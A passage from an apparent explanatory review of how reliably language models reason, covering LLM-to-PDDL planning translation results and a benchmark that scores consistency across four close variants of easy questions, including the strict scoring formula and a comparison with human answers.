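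Zhang and colleagues prove that the Judge's score tracks correctness, but they assume that solvable PDDL is rarely unfaithful, which is the point in doubt. Their results without the Judge are also inconsistent, since on blocks problems with misleading names, one comparison gives 0% solved and another gives 13% solved and faithful. A designer who relied on this method would still need to check the PDDL separately against the original request.

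Wording still matters when a language model translates the problem for a solver. The full system solved 98% of ordinary blocks problems but 71% of those in Mystery Blocksworld. LLM+P, an earlier translation method that used GPT-4o, fell from 87% to 37%. As with the stories about graph colouring, the wording affects the model that prepares the solver's input, not the solver itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their system, without more training, on planning trips and scheduling meetings. It solved 48% of the trip problems and 40% of the meeting problems, while LLM+P solved 16% and 12%. They give no results for Qwen2.5-7B before training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this ability came from training on the four planning domains.

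### Close variants of easy questions

An average score can hide failures on particular versions of a task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 sets of four closely related questions, with tasks such as counting objects in a picture or changing a string of letters by a simple rule. The questions in a set differ in names, clause order or visual details. The correct answer may also differ, so the test combines changes of wording with small changes of task.

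Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model would be right four times out of four on all four questions in a set. For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five correct answers, this is 5/15, or one third. The program multiplies the results for the four questions, so a single error in 24 answers reduces the score for the set from 100% to 33%.

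The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, where GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Most errors came from misreading images. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only sets, and these scores are a better guide to how they might handle a reworded planning problem. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, so the scores probably understate reliability on easy questions.

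When one of the 12 best models failed in a set, it usually failed on just one of the four questions. Different models often failed on the same question, so sensitivity to wording may not explain the pattern. In one set about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same variant and hardly any on the other three. That variant was probably harder in a way the researchers hadn't intended. In about 8% of wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed. People who had read about the general's tunnel made a similar mistake when they proposed operating on the tumour.

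Longer reasoning made models more consistent on text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on images fell by only three points. Shortening a model's reasoning to save money may therefore make it less reliable in a way that a test with one try per question would barely show.

The study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models, because the four people tested answered only the original question in each set, and only once. They worked without tools and were right 90.8% of the time. A person with that success rate would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time if errors were independent, but they rarely are. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives 70%, but the actual figure was 92.4% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. A fair comparison would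 need people to answer every variant several times, with enough time between attempts to forget their earlier answers.
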